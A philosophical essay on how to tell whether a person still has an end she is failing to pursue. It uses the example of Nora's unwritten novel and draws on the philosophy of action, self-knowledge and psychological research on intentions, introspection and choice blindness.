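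Finlay cannot imagine the smoker giving in while still intending never to smoke again, and thinks he has dropped that end. The smoker may have replaced it with another ("this will be the last, I swear") or resigned himself to his addiction. If he tells himself that the resolution hasn't yet taken effect in the Pacific time zone, he has changed the end and is deceiving himself about it. He may still *wish* that he would never smoke again.

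Defenders of instrumental irrationality say that the smoker kept his end and acted against it. Both sides should agree that he no longer has the end after the first puff, since he can't intend to achieve something he knows he has already failed at. They disagree about the few seconds in which he knowingly raises the lighter. If he is smoking intentionally, he presumably intends to smoke, so if the defenders are right, he has two intentions that he knows conflict. Asarnow notes in *On Not Getting Out of Bed* that, on the standard view, people can have such intentions, though it is irrational. So Finlay's inability to imagine the case doesn't settle the dispute. But the defenders need some sign of the other intention, such as a hand that keeps stopping halfway. If he lights up calmly, Finlay's description is better.

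Both descriptions leave out why the man made such a strict resolution. Tenenbaum, in *The Vice of Procrastination*, classes giving up smoking completely among the strict policies that people adopt as "rather desperate reactions to powerful temptations". On that view, the man's end is to be free of cigarettes, and "never again, from this moment" is a rule he adopted to achieve it. He can break the rule, or even drop it, and still have that end. If he throws the rest of the packet away and keeps his appointment at the clinic the next day, it would be wrong to say that he has abandoned the end of quitting. Finlay is probably right about the resolution, but it doesn't follow that the man has lost the end behind it.

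### The woman at the roller coaster

In Korsgaard's example, a woman wills to overcome her fear of riding roller coasters, but when the moment comes she walks away in terror. Finlay says that as she turns away she no longer seems at all resolved to ride. He adds that strong passions can make people lose sight of things they know. If she doesn't realise that she is defeating her own purpose, her mistake is in her beliefs. That may happen in a panic, but many people who lose their nerve know that they are failing to do what they set out to do.

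Finlay's description of that moment is hard to dispute. But what she does next matters more, because riding this roller coaster today is a means to overcoming her fear and there will be other rides. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, imagines two cowards who set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a murderous rabbit is in their way. One, Sticker, keeps his end and spends the rest of his life taking a few steps towards the rabbit, losing his nerve and going back to his hiding place. The other, Shifter, says "who needs this trinket?" and goes home. The woman resembles Sticker if she rejoins the queue every Saturday, and Shifter if she decides that roller coasters are silly.

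Finlay could say that Sticker drops the end each time he retreats and adopts it again each time he advances. This fits Sticker's movements, but it means he keeps changing his mind about the Grail, and nothing suggests that he does. It is simpler to suppose that he wanted to bring it home the whole time. Even so, Sticker is not a clear case of knowing refusal, because on each retreat he can believe he will succeed next time.

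Shifter never breaks the instrumental principle, because she always gives up the end before she can fail to take the means. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, considers explaining this kind of pattern by a higher end of leading a life free of danger no matter what. Each quest Shifter abandons would then be evidence that she has held this higher end throughout.

### What an intention does besides produce action

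Michael Bratman's view of intentions as elements of plans suggests other evidence of whether an agent still has an end. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that long before acting on an intention, an agent reasons about how to carry it out, tends not to reconsider it, and rules out plans she believes are incompatible with it. That is why Nora, having decided to visit her sister, turned down the other invitation without weighing it against the visit.

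We can look for the same marks in the novel case. Suppose Nora has refused a promotion because the new job starts at seven, asks other writers how they get going in the morning, and still treats writing the book as settled. It would be strange to say she had abandoned the book, even if she hasn't written a page since spring.

Some of these marks are better evidence than others. Reasoning about means is weak evidence because people can enjoy it for its own sake, as when they compare farmhouses they have no intention of buying. Nora also concludes that she must write in the mornings but doesn't go on to intend it, which is the point in dispute. Resistance to reconsideration is hard to tell apart from not thinking about the matter. Refusing the promotion is the most convincing mark, because she gave something up, whereas someone who was only daydreaming would have taken the job.

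But refusing the promotion is also something Nora *did* for the sake of the novel. So Bratman's marks can show that an end has survived even though the agent isn't taking the most obvious means to it, but not that it would survive with no effect on her conduct. Missing marks don't prove that she has dropped the end, either. Consistency and stability are also standards that a rational person's intentions meet, and a muddled person can intend something and still make plans that conflict with it.

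### Changing one's mind too easily

On Richard Holton's account, weakness of will is a kind of abandonment, although it was listed earlier as an alternative to abandonment. Philosophers have usually identified weakness of will with akrasia, acting against one's own judgment about what is best. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton argues that it is a failure to stick with a resolution when one should. A resolution is an intention that a person forms in order to defeat inclinations she expects to have later. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016) explains that Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions. Nora would intend to write at seven, and also intend not to let the appeal of the news deflect her. She is weak-willed if she unreasonably revises her resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

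People can revise a resolution too readily without akrasia, because temptation often changes their judgment first. At seven o'clock Nora may sincerely think that a quiet half-hour would do her more good than writing. If she then gives up her resolution to write, she is still doing what she judges best. Akrasia can also occur without a broken resolution. If she came to believe that she ought to drop the novel and spend the time with a sick parent, but carried on writing as planned, she would be acting against her judgment while keeping her resolution. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) stresses that Holton counts a revision as weak only when the person should not have made it, so changing the plan because a doctor has ordered rest would not qualify.

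Holton also claimed that people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean over-ready revision, and that akrasia is a philosophers' invention. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, which Holton co-wrote, calls that claim rash but maintains that the two ideas are distinct.

The distinction matters because people often treat criticism of Nora as evidence that she still has the end. If Holton is right, her friend can criticise her for *giving up* a resolution too easily without implying that she still has the end. Akrasia doesn't show that she has it either, since she can think it best to write without intending to. In both cases, she may have given up only the resolution about mornings, and her friend would have to find out whether she still aims to write the novel.

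### Staying in bed

Asarnow argues that someone can keep an intention and simply not carry it out. A person wakes up late, decides to get up immediately, and then lies there for a while before getting up. She intends to get up *now*, believes she intends it, and is able to do it, but she doesn't. Asarnow calls this execution failure. It differs from the kind of procrastination in which someone intends only to get up at some point in the next hour, and from absent-mindedness, in which she loses track of what she intended. It isn't instrumental irrationality either, because she doesn't think she has to do anything else first to get up.

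Some philosophers argue that if a person really intended to get up and didn't, she can't have been able to. Asarnow replies with the example of a driver who decides to pull away from a stop sign, then notices a dog in the road and changes her mind before she starts to move. She intended to pull away and was able to, but she didn't.

John Broome argues that an intention to do something is a disposition to do it, and that people do what they are disposed to do unless something prevents them. If nothing prevents the woman from getting up and she stays in bed, then she doesn't intend to get up. Asarnow answers that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary conflicts of desire, since many philosophers think of desires as dispositions too. Suppose someone wants a coffee and also wants a seltzer, and can order either but not both. Nothing outside her prevents her from acting on either desire, so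 by Broome's reasoning she would have to act on both. Since people do have conflicting desires, one motive must be able to stop another from producing action. The woman's desire to stay in bed could therefore stop her from acting on her intention to get up.

Broome could insist that only something external can block a disposition, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Asarnow thinks few philosophers would accept both this claim and the others Broome needs. Sungho Choi, for instance, holds that nothing internal can block a disposition, but denies that each desire or intention brings its own disposition to act.

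This is a good answer to Broome, but it shows only that execution failure is possible. Asarnow's evidence that it happens is partly his own experience, since it seems to him that he has done it many times. But someone who remembers intending to get up "now" may have intended to get up in a minute. More persuasive evidence is that such people often get up eventually without deciding again, which suggests that the first decision was still in force.

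Execution failure could therefore be a good explanation for one of Nora's mornings, but it is less plausible for three hundred in a row. If she had shown no other sign of keeping the end by then, the better explanation would be that she had abandoned it.

### Why no single morning decides it

Each of Nora's mornings, taken alone, is compatible with finishing the book. Tenenbaum's main example of this is somebody who wants to write a novel roughly as good as he can make it. At almost any moment he would rather do something else, as long as he still finishes the novel, and five more minutes with the newspaper will never determine whether he does. He would rather write at every opportunity than fail to finish, but most of all he would like to finish the novel and still have time for football and lunch. If he does what he prefers at every moment, he will never write the book.

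Tenenbaum concludes that no single choice in such a series has to be irrational, even though making all of them is. The novelist has no exact last moment to start, because how good the book has to be and when he has to finish it are both vague. On this account, he is always permitted to write when he would prefer not to, and he has to use that permission often enough.

Finlay's treatment of the smoker depended on finding one act that the man knew was incompatible with his end. Tenenbaum's novelist performs no such act. He can keep his end for years and fail to take sufficient means to it without ever knowingly refusing a necessary step. Procrastination is therefore a better example of instrumental irrationality than the smoker or the roller coaster. Finlay might reply that the novelist isn't violating the form of the instrumental norm that Finlay attacked, which concerns necessary means and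 a particular time. That seems correct, but then a person can be irrational about means in a way that Finlay's argument doesn't address.

It doesn't follow that Nora is procrastinating. Tenenbaum's procrastinator starts a project and fails to complete it properly, without meeting unexpected obstacles and *without ever changing her mind*, so Nora fits the description only if she has kept the end. Her mornings could have looked the same if she had quietly lost interest in March.

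What Nora does later also matters. If she finishes a good novel in reasonable time, and not by luck, Tenenbaum thinks her idle mornings were not irrational with respect to the novel. They were part of writing it, as a cook's early missteps are part of baking the cake. He also says that while someone is watching television, it may not yet be settled whether she is frittering away her life. So in June it may not be settled whether Nora is being irrational about her novel, even if it is settled whether she still means to write it.

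Tenenbaum doubts, however, that anyone intends a long-term activity if she does nothing that counts as engaging in it. Brunero thinks this requirement is too strong. He imagines deciding to swim in a race tomorrow and believing that he must register online. Registration is about to close, he has had plenty of time to think about it, and he still doesn't intend to register. This looks like a textbook case of instrumental irrationality, but he hasn't done anything towards swimming in the race. Since Tenenbaum's theory applies to ends that people are already pursuing in action, it is unclear how he would count as irrational on that theory.

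Tenenbaum's book offers a way to avoid this problem. Most actions have gaps, as when someone baking a cake stops to check on the cat, and an intention could be an action with a gap at the beginning. Brunero answers that a gap needs something on either side. If the swimmer never takes any steps, there is no action for the gap to belong to, just as no hole remains after someone eats the doughnut.

In reply, Tenenbaum says that a swimmer who has turned down a party because of the race has already taken means to it. This is Bratman's point about incompatible plans, except that Tenenbaum counts the refusal as part of the action. He is less sure what to say about a swimmer whose intention has no effect on what he does, and suggests that this swimmer's incoherence may lie in his beliefs. Like the unwritten book review, Brunero's example makes it plausible that an intention can come before any outward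 step, but Brunero stipulates that the swimmer has the intention. Someone who had to find out whether the swimmer intended to race would want evidence such as his turning down the party.

### Does a better plan reveal an end that was already there?

After a month of football and e-mail, Tenenbaum's novelist may decide that he needs a rule, such as writing two pages a day. A strict rule, such as writing from nine to seven, leaves no room for a friend's wedding. But a loose rule allows exceptions that are each harmless, and he can make so many that he gets little written, as he did before he had the rule. Psychologists have studied whether more specific plans help, and their results bear on whether people who fail to act had the end in the first place.

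Strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour, but on average by less than it changes their intentions. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, covered 47 experimental tests in which an intervention had given one group stronger intentions than a comparison group. The groups' intentions differed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), but their behaviour differed by only 0.36. These averages don't show why. Some participants may have kept their intentions and failed to act, and others may have changed their minds after filling in the questionnaire.

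Experiments on if-then plans come closer to separating the end from the means. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, links a situation to an action: "If I have poured my coffee, then I will open the manuscript." In a 2002 trial with 248 students, Sarah Milne, Sheila Orbell and Sheeran gave one group material meant to motivate them to exercise. A second group got the same material and also wrote down when and where they would exercise, and a control group did neither. Over the following week, 38% of the control group exercised, compared with 35% of those who got only the material and 91% of those who also made a plan. Although the material strengthened people's intentions, only the group that also made a plan exercised more, and planning produced no measurable further change in their motivation.

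Most effects are smaller than that. Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people achieved their goals. In 2024 Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer reviewed 642 tests in *The When and How of Planning* and found effects of between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The effects were larger among people who were highly motivated to pursue the goal. But in a 2018 study by Mariana Carrera and colleagues, 877 gym members either scheduled their visits for the next two weeks or recorded their past ones, and scheduling did not increase attendance. Nora has to do the same thing every morning, so her problem is more like theirs than like exercising once in a week.

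Where plans do work, they are evidence that people can have an end and still fail to act on it. Students in Milne's trial were randomly assigned to make a plan or not, so the groups should have started with much the same ends. Many of the students who didn't exercise would presumably have done so if they had also written down a time and a place. It is hard to believe that exercising wasn't already an end of theirs and that writing down those details would have made it one. Writing a plan might strengthen a person's commitment as well as supplying a means, but the questionnaires showed no sign of this, although people may not report such things accurately.

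The trials don't show that the students still had the end when they failed to act. A student without a plan might have intended on Monday to exercise, then dropped the idea on Thursday evening when she was tempted to stay home, whereas a student with a plan was already on her way. Others may have forgotten. Finlay could accept either explanation, since neither involves knowingly refusing the means to an end that one still has.

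Nora's friend could likewise ask her to write down when and where she will work tomorrow. If she does, and then starts writing without any new argument for the novel, she probably already had the end and lacked a workable way of acting on it. If she makes the plan and it fails, the gym study suggests that the failure is only weak evidence that she has abandoned the novel. If she agrees that she will never finish without a fixed time but still won't name one, she is refusing something she believes is necessary, which is stronger evidence of abandonment than any single idle morning.

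## Does asking the agent settle what its ends are?

Nora's friend could ask her what her end is, which is quicker than working it out from her mornings. Nora has already said, sincerely, that she is set on finishing the novel. People normally accept such answers, and McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, describes this practice as a default. If a sane, sincere and attentive adult says that she has a yearning for plum pudding, others presume that she is right. Anyone who doubts her has to point to conduct that strongly suggests otherwise and explain how she came to be wrong about herself. Philosophers call this standing first-person authority. How much it can settle about Nora's end depends on where it comes from.

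### Witnesses and deciders

Nora's intention may be a state that she detects in herself and reports. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, separates two advantages she could have in doing this. She may be more reliable about her own mind than other people are, which he calls privileged access, and she may have a method that works only on her own mind, which he calls peculiar access. For example, Jim knows that he wants tea without watching himself walk to the kettle, but he has to guess from Pam's habits that she wants coffee, and he guesses wrong. Byrne thinks people often have peculiar access to their moods without privileged access.

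Nora's answer could instead express a decision. A diner who tells the waiter "I'll have the soup" is making a choice, not reporting something he has found out about himself, and it would be odd for the waiter to ask for his evidence. Her answer could also help make itself true. If Nora says that she is finishing the book and then, because she has said so, refuses a job that starts at seven, her answer has helped commit her to finishing it.

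If she is sincere, she isn't lying to end an awkward conversation, but she could still be wrong. She could be ignorant, because her interest faded over the spring and she hasn't noticed. She could be deceiving herself, because she has told everyone for ten years that she is a writer and would hate to find out otherwise. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, draw a similar distinction between thoughts that people try to keep out of mind and mental processes that consciousness can't reach, and they consider the latter the more common source of error. Or there may be nothing for her to be right about, because the novel attracts her on some days and not on others and she has never made up her mind.

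### Making up one's mind

Gareth Evans pointed out that someone asked whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about the state of the world rather than examining herself. Her conclusion about the war is also her answer about her belief. Richard Moran has built a general theory on this observation. He argues that people can speak for their own attitudes because they form those attitudes by deliberating. Someone who wonders whether she intends to go to the cinema tonight can answer by deciding whether to go.

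Moran accepts that people can also learn about their own desires from others. A patient might learn from her therapist that she wants revenge. But if she sees no reason for revenge herself, she knows about the desire only as an outsider would, and Moran describes her as alienated from it. McGeer retells Moran's thought experiment about a person who perceives her own mind without error but has no influence over it. She would be the best possible witness to her own ends, but she would still lack the authority people ordinarily respect when they ask someone what she means to do.

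Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved never to gamble again and now stands in front of a casino. The gambler looks to his resolution for help but finds none, because it lasts only as long as he goes on endorsing it. Similarly, if Nora answers her friend with "Well, I did resolve to in January", she is giving evidence about herself, and her friend may notice that she hasn't said she will do it.

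This explains why nobody else can answer for Nora, but it creates a problem for a friend who wants to know what her end has been since March. If Nora makes up her mind by answering, her answer may give her the end at that moment. She could adopt the novel as her end each time somebody mentions it and drop it by the next morning, and every answer would be true. The friend would learn what her end is now, but very little about what it was on those earlier mornings.

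### Desires that don't follow judgment

Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, argues that Moran's theory fits belief much better than desire. Someone who judges that it is raining thereby believes it. But someone can judge that it would be good to cycle to work and still want to drive, or judge that a day of old films would be a waste and want one anyway. Moran himself admits that a person can be attracted to an activity precisely because it is disgusting, and he doesn't treat this as a breakdown of reason. So people can't generally find out what they want by working out what is good.

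Perhaps people work out what is attractive to *them*. Webber agrees that people can form desires this way, for instance by comparing two jobs. But to tell whether a shorter commute makes a job more attractive, a person must already know how much she minds commuting. Watching her own behaviour may not tell her. In Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel sets out to drown his cats in the Seine to prove that he isn't sentimental, but at the water's edge he finds that he can't. He had misread plenty of evidence about how he treated the cats. Webber prefers Sartre's own suggestion that desires show in how things appear, as when an alarm clock sounds like an order to get up. On this view, a person can find out what she wants by noticing how a prospect strikes her.

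Webber concludes that intentions have no authority unless people form them with due regard to their desires. That seems too strong. Daniel did intend to drown the cats, and if someone had stopped him on the way to the river and asked, he would have been right to say so. He just didn't know whether he would go through with it. Having an end requires being settled on it, and Daniel was settled, so the objection leaves Moran's account of ends mostly intact. It does help explain why people so often fail to carry out sincere decisions. Nora, for example, may decide to write the novel without any idea of how she will feel in front of a blank page at seven in the morning.

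### Finding out what one wants

Byrne thinks that people can learn their desires by looking outward after all. If a companion asks whether he wants to eat at the Indian restaurant across the street or the sushi bar across town, he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, and hardly any of that is about his own mind. He first considers the rule that if something is the best option, you should believe that you want to do it. But he would also be happy with sushi, and the rule misses that desire. It also credits him with desires he doesn't have. Dinner with a tedious man who would take offence at a refusal may be his best option, and he doesn't want to go. So he changes the rule:

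> If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.

Here "φing" stands for any action, and "desirable" means having the pleasant or excellent qualities that cause people to want things.

The matching rule for belief is "if p, believe that you believe that p". Anyone who applies it already believes p, so the resulting belief is always true. The rule for desire is only mostly reliable. Byrne imagines lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride in the sun would be delightful, but neither wanting to go nor thinking that he wants to. The bicycle is right there and there is nothing good about staying on the sofa, so if he wanted to cycle, he would have no reason not to be cycling. In general, he holds that people don't apply the rule when they believe that they intend to do something incompatible with the desirable option, and that this alternative is neither desirable in itself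 nor better overall.

On this account, people sometimes learn what they want by noticing that they aren't taking easily available means. An observer would use the same evidence. But the exception gives a strange result for Nora. She can go on believing that she wants to write if she thinks the news is a pleasant way to start the day, but she should conclude that she doesn't want to write if she thinks her news habit is worthless. Yet people who despise what they do instead of working are often the ones who most want to be working. Byrne's conditions don't distinguish the man on the sofa, who is listless, from Nora, who may be in the grip of a habit.

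Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, thinks that finding out what one wants can take imagination and a good deal of work. In Lawlor's example, Katherine is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and that she feels something like envy when an acquaintance becomes pregnant. She tries saying "I want another child" and sees whether it continues to seem right. She might then notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and conclude that she really wants to have him all over again. Lawlor describes this as an inference about causes. Katherine asks what keeps bringing her back to these images and names the desire that would best explain them. When she has identified it correctly, the images usually change too, and she moves from wondering whether she wants a child to wondering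 how they would manage.

Katherine can be wrong about what she wants. Lawlor observes that some people find it so uncomfortable not to know what they want that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it. A feeling of relief is therefore weak evidence that the answer is true. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus offers a further test for desires connected with pleasure: whether getting the thing brings the pleasure the person anticipated. By that test, other people may know what Katherine wants better than she does. In one of Marcus's examples, Issa is hungry but can't tell what for, and her roommate Rudy, who has seen this many times, tells her that she wants ice cream.

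Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, asks why Issa should ever know what she wants better than Rudy does. On the most widely held theory, desires are dispositions, so knowing what she wants means knowing what she would do in various circumstances, and a roommate with a good memory might predict that just as well. Yet a man stranded in the desert seems to know that he wants water in a way that nobody else could. Peterson concludes that not all desires are dispositions, and that people know some of their desires by feeling attracted to things.

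Rudy can tell Issa what she wants, but he can't decide for her to have ice cream. Lawlor likewise separates the question of what Katherine wants from the question of what her ends are to be. Katherine could find out that she wants a second child and still sensibly decide against having one. So Nora's friend might ask whether Nora wants to write this book, which Nora would have to investigate and could get wrong, or whether she is going to write it, which she would have to decide.

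### Answers that help to make themselves true

Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, doubts that there is always a fact for someone like Katherine to discover. He describes standing in a record shop and wondering whether he wants a CD more than he wants to keep his fifteen dollars. How much a person wants something depends partly on how strongly it moves her to act and partly on how strongly she feels about it, and the two can differ. Someone might be very happy to find her office clean but never clean it, yet go out in the rain for another cup of coffee she will barely enjoy. Baker can't say which she wants more, and he doubts that motivation and feeling can be combined on a common scale. The problem is worse for large questions such as whether to have children, because people's feelings about them vary so much over time.

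Baker compares a person's judgment about what she wants most to a court's ruling on a question the law leaves open. For example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and nobody has said whether it covers skateboards. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a court's ruling in such a case partly determines what the law is. The judge may believe that she is only reporting the law, but her ruling becomes correct because police and lawyers act on it. Baker argues that a person's judgment can likewise partly determine what she wants most. If Nora concludes that she would rather write than have a quiet start to the day, she will tend to plan around writing and use her willpower to support it, and those tendencies are part of what it is to want it more. He allows that such judgments can be false, that weakness of will can defeat them, and that they often leave the matter partly unsettled.

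The comparison also shows how a judgment of this kind could fail. The ruling would change nothing if no police officer enforced it and no later court followed it. Nora can fail to write on Tuesday and still be disposed to write. But if her judgment has similarly made no difference to her plans or to how she spends a free Sunday, it hasn't produced the tendencies that would make it true.

McGeer gives other people a larger role in this. They rely on what Nora says about herself to predict what she will do, so they hold her to it, and she learns to hold herself to it too. On this view, an avowal is a commitment, and her authority consists in her ability to keep her words and conduct consistent. When they diverge, she can retract what she said, apologise, explain, make an excuse or change what she does.

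Moran thinks that a person is alienated from his own attitudes to the extent that he has to manage himself into doing what he has already concluded he should do. McGeer disagrees, and draws her examples from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. The vicar, Farebrother, loves Mary Garth but has resolved to help young Fred Vincy marry her. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances with Mary. He warns Fred and confesses the temptation to him, to make it harder to give in. Farebrother's precautions against himself are good evidence that helping Fred is his end.

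The banker Bulstrode, by contrast, never doubts that he is serving God, and he acts on his conclusions without struggle. He has handled stolen goods and cheated people, and Eliot traces his conduct to an "immense need of being something important and predominating". He sincerely avows his end and believes he lives up to it, but he is wrong about what drives him. So an avowal can guide a person's whole life without being a reliable statement of his ends.

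Nora has the opposite problem. She says she will finish the novel but doesn't write it. If her avowal was a report, her conduct is evidence that the report was false. If it was a decision, she did make it, and has since either abandoned the end or failed to act on it. If it was a commitment, she owes her friend a chapter, an excuse or a retraction, and McGeer's account explains why the friend may press her for one of these. But an insincere promise binds as much as a sincere one, so Nora's obligation doesn't show that she has the end.

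Her response to being pressed is better evidence, as it was on Brunero's account of intending. If she repeats the same sentence for years without paying the debt, the friend can reasonably stop presuming it is true. All this requires a speaker whom others can hold to her word, which is one reason the declared purposes of organisations and the self-reports of language models raise problems of their own.

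### Wrong about why

Psychologists have tested people's accounts of themselves, though more often their accounts of causes than of ends. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found that position affected their choices.

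In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and said instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. People also blamed things that had no effect. Of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, 55% said that the noise had lowered their ratings, when it hadn't. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses using theories about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing the actual causes.

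In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited work in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme had carried it on. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the shoppers in their stocking study might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Critics objected that they had never defined the mental processes they meant and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When these critics reanalysed one related study, they found clear signs that people did have access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

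The stocking study gives little reason to doubt people about what they are aiming at, because a shopper who wrongly credits the knit for her choice is still right that she was trying to pick the best pair. It poses a bigger problem for Lawlor's method, because Katherine has to explain why she keeps thinking about babies, and she may settle on whatever desire sounds plausible for a young mother.

In one experiment on attitudes that Nisbett and Wilson review, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, while leading them to believe they were free to refuse. The students' opinions shifted towards the essays, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. People may likewise misremember what they used to want, so "I have always wanted to write this book" deserves less trust than "I am going to write it".

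### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues came closer to testing preferences themselves in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the switch at once on about 13% of these trials, or about 26% counting those where they said afterwards that something had seemed odd. On the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

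Choice blindness also occurs with opinions that people care about more. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and, after they answered, secretly reversed the wording of two statements. About 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it. But in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the task in which people choose between faces, and had an interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With that help, people detected the swap 80% of the time. Much of the blindness therefore seems to come from not attending to the choice, and people can correct it.

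These results bear more directly on ends than the stockings experiment does, because participants sincerely claimed preferences opposite to those they had just expressed. Still, preferring one stranger's face to another is very different from being settled on a project, and many participants may have had no firm preference at first. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. This fits Baker's idea that judging that one wants something can help make it true. It also counts against treating such judgments as authoritative, since the experimenter's card trick produced the judgment here.

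### What people say they would pay

Economists compare what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (2001) and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. Later reviews found a smaller gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of stated to actual values of 1.35 across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, though a few extreme results pulled the average higher. For consumer goods alone, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found an average overstatement of about 21% in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (2020).

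Most of these people were probably not lying. In *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (1999), Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor told participants about the tendency to overstate before asking them, and the hypothetical answers fell to about the level of the real ones. List found, however, that the warning corrected the answers of ordinary buyers of sports cards but not those of experienced dealers.

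This gap concerns how much people will give up for something they want, and it doesn't show that they don't want it. Someone who says she would give thirty dollars to clean up a river, and then gives ten, presumably wants a cleaner river. John Dewey held that the care people take over the means measures how much they value the end. On that view, the ten dollars would be the better guide to how much she values a cleaner river, although she may have given less because she had rent to pay. Nora could be right that she means to finish the novel and still overestimate how many mornings she will give it, so her friend should trust her estimate less than her statement that she means to finish.

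## Is having an end anything more than being disposed to act for it?

If Nora is right that she means to finish her novel, this may be because she has a tendency to act for that end. On this view, she has the end if she would write in suitable circumstances, even if none have come up since March. Her end would then differ from her actual conduct, but knowing it would still mean knowing what she would do for it. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody can establish what a person intends without already treating her behaviour as a way of getting it.

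### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe writes that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. She sets aside idle wishes, hopes and pangs of longing, and holds that someone who does nothing towards getting a thing does not want it in the sense that interests her. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* explains that she wants to oppose the view that an intention can be complete inside a person who never does anything to carry it out.

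Her main example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house where the leaders of a murderous state live. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison. Suppose the man is in on the plot, and we ask why he is moving his arm up and down. He is working the pump. He is doing that to refill the water supply, and he is refilling the supply to poison the inhabitants. Each answer is a wider description of the same arm movement, and each gives the end to which the previous description was the means. The last is the intention with which he does all the rest. The pump also beats out a rhythm, but if he hadn't noticed this until somebody mentioned it, the rhythm is not part of the series.

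Now suppose he knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." Anscombe asks whether he can determine his intentions just by stating them. If pumping is his ordinary work, he may be telling the truth. But if the poisoner hired him to pump this water, and he knew it was poisoned, then pumping poisoned water is the job he took. He can say that he only wanted the money, but not that he meant to pump water and didn't mean to pump poisoned water. His word can settle which description he was acting under only when his conduct fits more than one.

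Asking "why?" would also show whether some of what Nora does in the morning is for the sake of the novel. If she makes coffee to wake herself up for writing, the coffee is a step towards the novel even if she never reaches the desk. If she makes it because she likes coffee, the series of questions ends there. She may read the news for no particular reason, which Anscombe accepts as an answer. But the questions always start from something a person is doing, so they reveal only the ends of her actions. If nothing in Nora's day leads up to the novel, they can't show whether it is also an end of hers.

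### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden argued in *Free Action* (1961) that wanting something can't be a cause of getting it. On his view, we must be able to describe a cause without mentioning its effect, as we can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion it sets off. We could describe an inner tension or twinge this way, but a description that left out food would also leave out what made the twinge a desire *for food*. He concluded that a desire is not an inner event of this kind. In *Von Wright’s theory of action and the “Logical Connection Argument”*, Schumann sums up Melden's point as the claim that we cannot identify an intention independently of the action intended.

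That claim is weaker than it sounds as an answer to whether ends can be identified apart from means. We have to mention a novel to say what Nora wants, but we can do so even if no novel exists. Melden himself allows that a man who is tied up or fasting may want food and do nothing to get it. A penniless man outside a food shop may want the food and refuse to steal it. Melden insists only that such a man wants *to get* the food. In his circumstances, getting it would also be stealing, and he doesn't want to steal.

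The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright thought that Melden had the right idea but had stated it badly. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) he set out a pattern of practical inference:

Suppose an agent *A* intends to bring about *p* and thinks that he must do *a* to bring it about. *A* therefore sets himself to do *a*.

"Sets himself" allows for A trying and failing, and a fuller version also allows for him forgetting the time or being prevented. Von Wright proposed this pattern as the way to explain human action. As *Explanation and Understanding Revisited* points out, the pattern's premises contain no laws, and he denied that it implicitly relied on any laws linking intentions to behaviour.

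He argues that we can't verify the conclusion without verifying the premises. Suppose a man's finger presses a button and a bell rings. To establish that the man set himself to ring the bell, and wasn't just leaning on the wall, we have to establish that he was aiming at the ringing and thought pressing the button would produce it.

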